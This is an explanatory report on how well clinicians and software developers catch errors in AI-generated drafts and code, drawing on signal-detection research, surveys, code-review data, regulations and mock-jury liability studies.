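The decision rule given earlier implies that demanding stronger evidence before flagging a draft can be sensible when errors are rare. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.7, like the better of the two MEDEC doctors, might consider a missed error exactly as bad as a false alarm. If half of the drafts contain an error, this reviewer's best threshold catches 80% of the errors and flags 20% of the correct drafts. If only 5% of the drafts contain one, the best threshold catches 19% of the errors and flags about 0.5% of the correct drafts, even though the reviewer is just as skilled.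 If a missed error is instead ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at the 5% rate catches 68% and flags 11%.

The evidence for the effect comes from visual tasks, such as finding letters on a screen, weapons in luggage, hazards on the road and tumors in mammograms. Someone who reads an AI's explanation isn't looking for one familiar shape, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The closest evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Programmers caught fewer silent defects when a correct task separated the defect from a visible failure, but only six people had tasks in that order. The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking an AI's work at first, then no longer checking once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are recollections from a small group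 of students and professionals, so they suggest how checking might fade but don't measure how much it does.

Some misses may be hasty responses. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a response. A doctor can usually reopen a note, but has no reason to without suspecting a mistake. Other remedies have worked less well. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when they had to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

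Becker and colleagues had more success with "probes", extra images that contain a known target. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. Later experiments suggested that probes work by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly help people find targets that look like those in the probes.

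A hospital could plant known errors among its AI drafts and tell reviewers afterward which ones they missed, much as airport security projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. It would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the documents. But if the results carry over to text, planting wrong doses would do little to help doctors notice omissions. Planting errors may also be no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

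### Attention over a long shift

A separate problem is that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes it as well documented in people who monitor for rare signals. AHRQ warns that it could affect clinicians who review a reliable AI.

That concern is reasonable, but the original experiments are a poor model of reading. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. An AI's explanation also stays on the screen. A tired doctor may read it less carefully at the end of a shift, but an experiment would have to place equally difficult errors early and late in the day to show that. The low-prevalence effect is a better-supported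 concern because it occurs in trained experts and with images that stay in view.

### How many errors get through

Even if reviewers become less careful as AI improves, patients can still be safer. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain an error, and *h* the share of those drafts in which the reviewer catches it. Then

share of drafts that go out with an error = *e*(1 − *h*)

Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 33% of the errors, as the primary care doctors did with AI-drafted messages. Now suppose that a better model halves the error rate, but reviewers relax and catch only 16%, about the rate for the junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's information.

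| | Old model | Better model, relaxed reviewers | Better model, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| Drafts that go out with an error | 3.35% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The better model without review is safer than the old model with it. When reviewers catch only a third of errors, this is true of any new model that makes more than a third fewer errors. Effective review is harder to replace with a better model. If reviewers had caught 80% of the old model's errors, only 1% of drafts would have gone out with an error. Halving both the error rate and the detection rate would raise that to 1.5%.

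The formula gives the risk per draft, not the total harm. If the better model leads staff to send twice as many drafts, 4.2 drafts with errors go out for every 3.35 that did before. The remaining errors may also be more serious than the ones the new model avoids. The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers can introduce.

A fall in corrections could mean a better model, weaker checking or both, and a hospital would find it hard to tell which from its own records. In the example, reviewers correct about 16 errors per 1,000 drafts with the old model and four with the new one. If they had stayed as careful as before, they would have corrected about eight with the new model. Edits to discharge drafts were a similarly poor guide to how well doctors had read them.

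### What clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. They mostly used ChatGPT, most often for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

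These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them (64%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. They estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, and a stricter rule about checking would use up some of that time.

If clinicians caught 33% of the errors in the drafts they checked and none in the rest, checking 70% of drafts would lower the overall detection rate to 23%. In the earlier example, the share of drafts sent with an error would rise from 3.35% to about 3.8%. The increase would be smaller if clinicians chose to check the riskier drafts, but the survey did not measure whether they did.

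People who trusted AI more checked less of its output (correlation −0.31). Those who had found a serious error checked 74% of the output, compared with 64% for those who had not. The researchers suggest that encountering errors may make people more careful, but people who check more drafts also have more chances to find an error. Some of the 20 users who had never found a serious error had presumably missed one.

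The 70% figure is self-reported and comes from one hospital, and 40% of the people invited were included in the analysis. It also measures how often people check, not how well they do it.

### More code than people can review

Software companies keep better records of who reviewed what. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI but can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

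The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers seem to have paid less attention to all the code, not just the AI-written code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments.

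Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Changes with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests (proposed code changes) that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

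Despite the thinner review, the company in He's study saw no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. The share even fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts can miss a good deal:

- A revert requires someone to notice the fault, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes.
- Developers often repair a fault instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, though some of those fixes may have addressed old faults.
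- Rapid growth dilutes the measure, because this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer of them.
- Code can become harder to understand and maintain without anyone reverting it.

He and colleagues did look for extra repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files, and they did not count repairs by the author's colleagues. Even if the share of reverts stayed constant, the company would have about three times as many faulty changes, because the total volume had tripled.

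### What the rules assume about reviewers

Regulators often rely on professionals' ability to check an AI without specifying what share of errors they must catch. In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this condition in January 2026. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images.

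The test concerns what the software lets a clinician do and doesn't measure how often clinicians succeed. A program could show its evidence clearly enough to pass even if busy doctors missed most of its errors.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), and disregard or override that output. The requirement was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. Awareness alone may not help much, since planted errors misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

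The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, took a simpler position in April 2024. According to Ashoo, its policy makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation, but still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions.

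### The legal risk of overriding an AI

Doctors who reject an AI's advice and turn out to be wrong may be more likely to lose a malpractice case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios in November. In the main experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The table gives the brain bleed results, as reported by Bettelheim and in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

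| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its negative results are sometimes wrong (rate given) | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

A radiologist who wrongly dismissed a bleed the AI had found was much more likely to lose the case than one who missed the same bleed when the AI missed it too. Bettelheim reports that participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist.

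Another experiment suggests that agreeing with an AI can protect doctors even when the treatment they give is the same. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of these doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

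| Raters and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US public, standard | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| US public, nonstandard | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German physicians, standard | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| German physicians, nonstandard | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant for the US public, but only the difference for the nonstandard dose was significant for the German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in which accepting or rejecting a nonstandard recommendation made no significant difference. But a doctor who rejected that recommendation gave the standard dose, so the credit for standard care may have offset the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

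These results give doctors a legal incentive to act on any finding, whether it's theirs or the AI's, rather than to agree with the AI in every case. If an AI flags a bleed that the radiologist doesn't see, dismissing the flag carries a serious legal risk, while ordering another scan carries little. If the radiologist sees a bleed that the AI missed, reporting it is still the safer choice, because half of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI. This incentive discourages doctors from dismissing the AI's alarms, even when the alarms are false, and could lead to unnecessary scans and treatment.

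Radiologists may reduce their legal risk by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already visible, nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so a hospital could adopt the second reading for legal protection even if it caught no more errors. The second reading would also take time away from other patients.

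In all of these experiments, people read short accounts online without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case as a jury, and there are few real cases for comparison. Fear of liability may already affect who uses AI. In the Romanian survey, 25% of regular users worried about liability, compared with 50% of the others.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such a law could make doctors more willing to override an AI if it also covered harm from rejecting the AI's advice. But it would also reduce doctors' legal risk from accepting an answer without checking it. Telling courts how often the AI is wrong might ease the pressure on doctors to agree with it, without removing the legal risk that gives them a reason to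 check.
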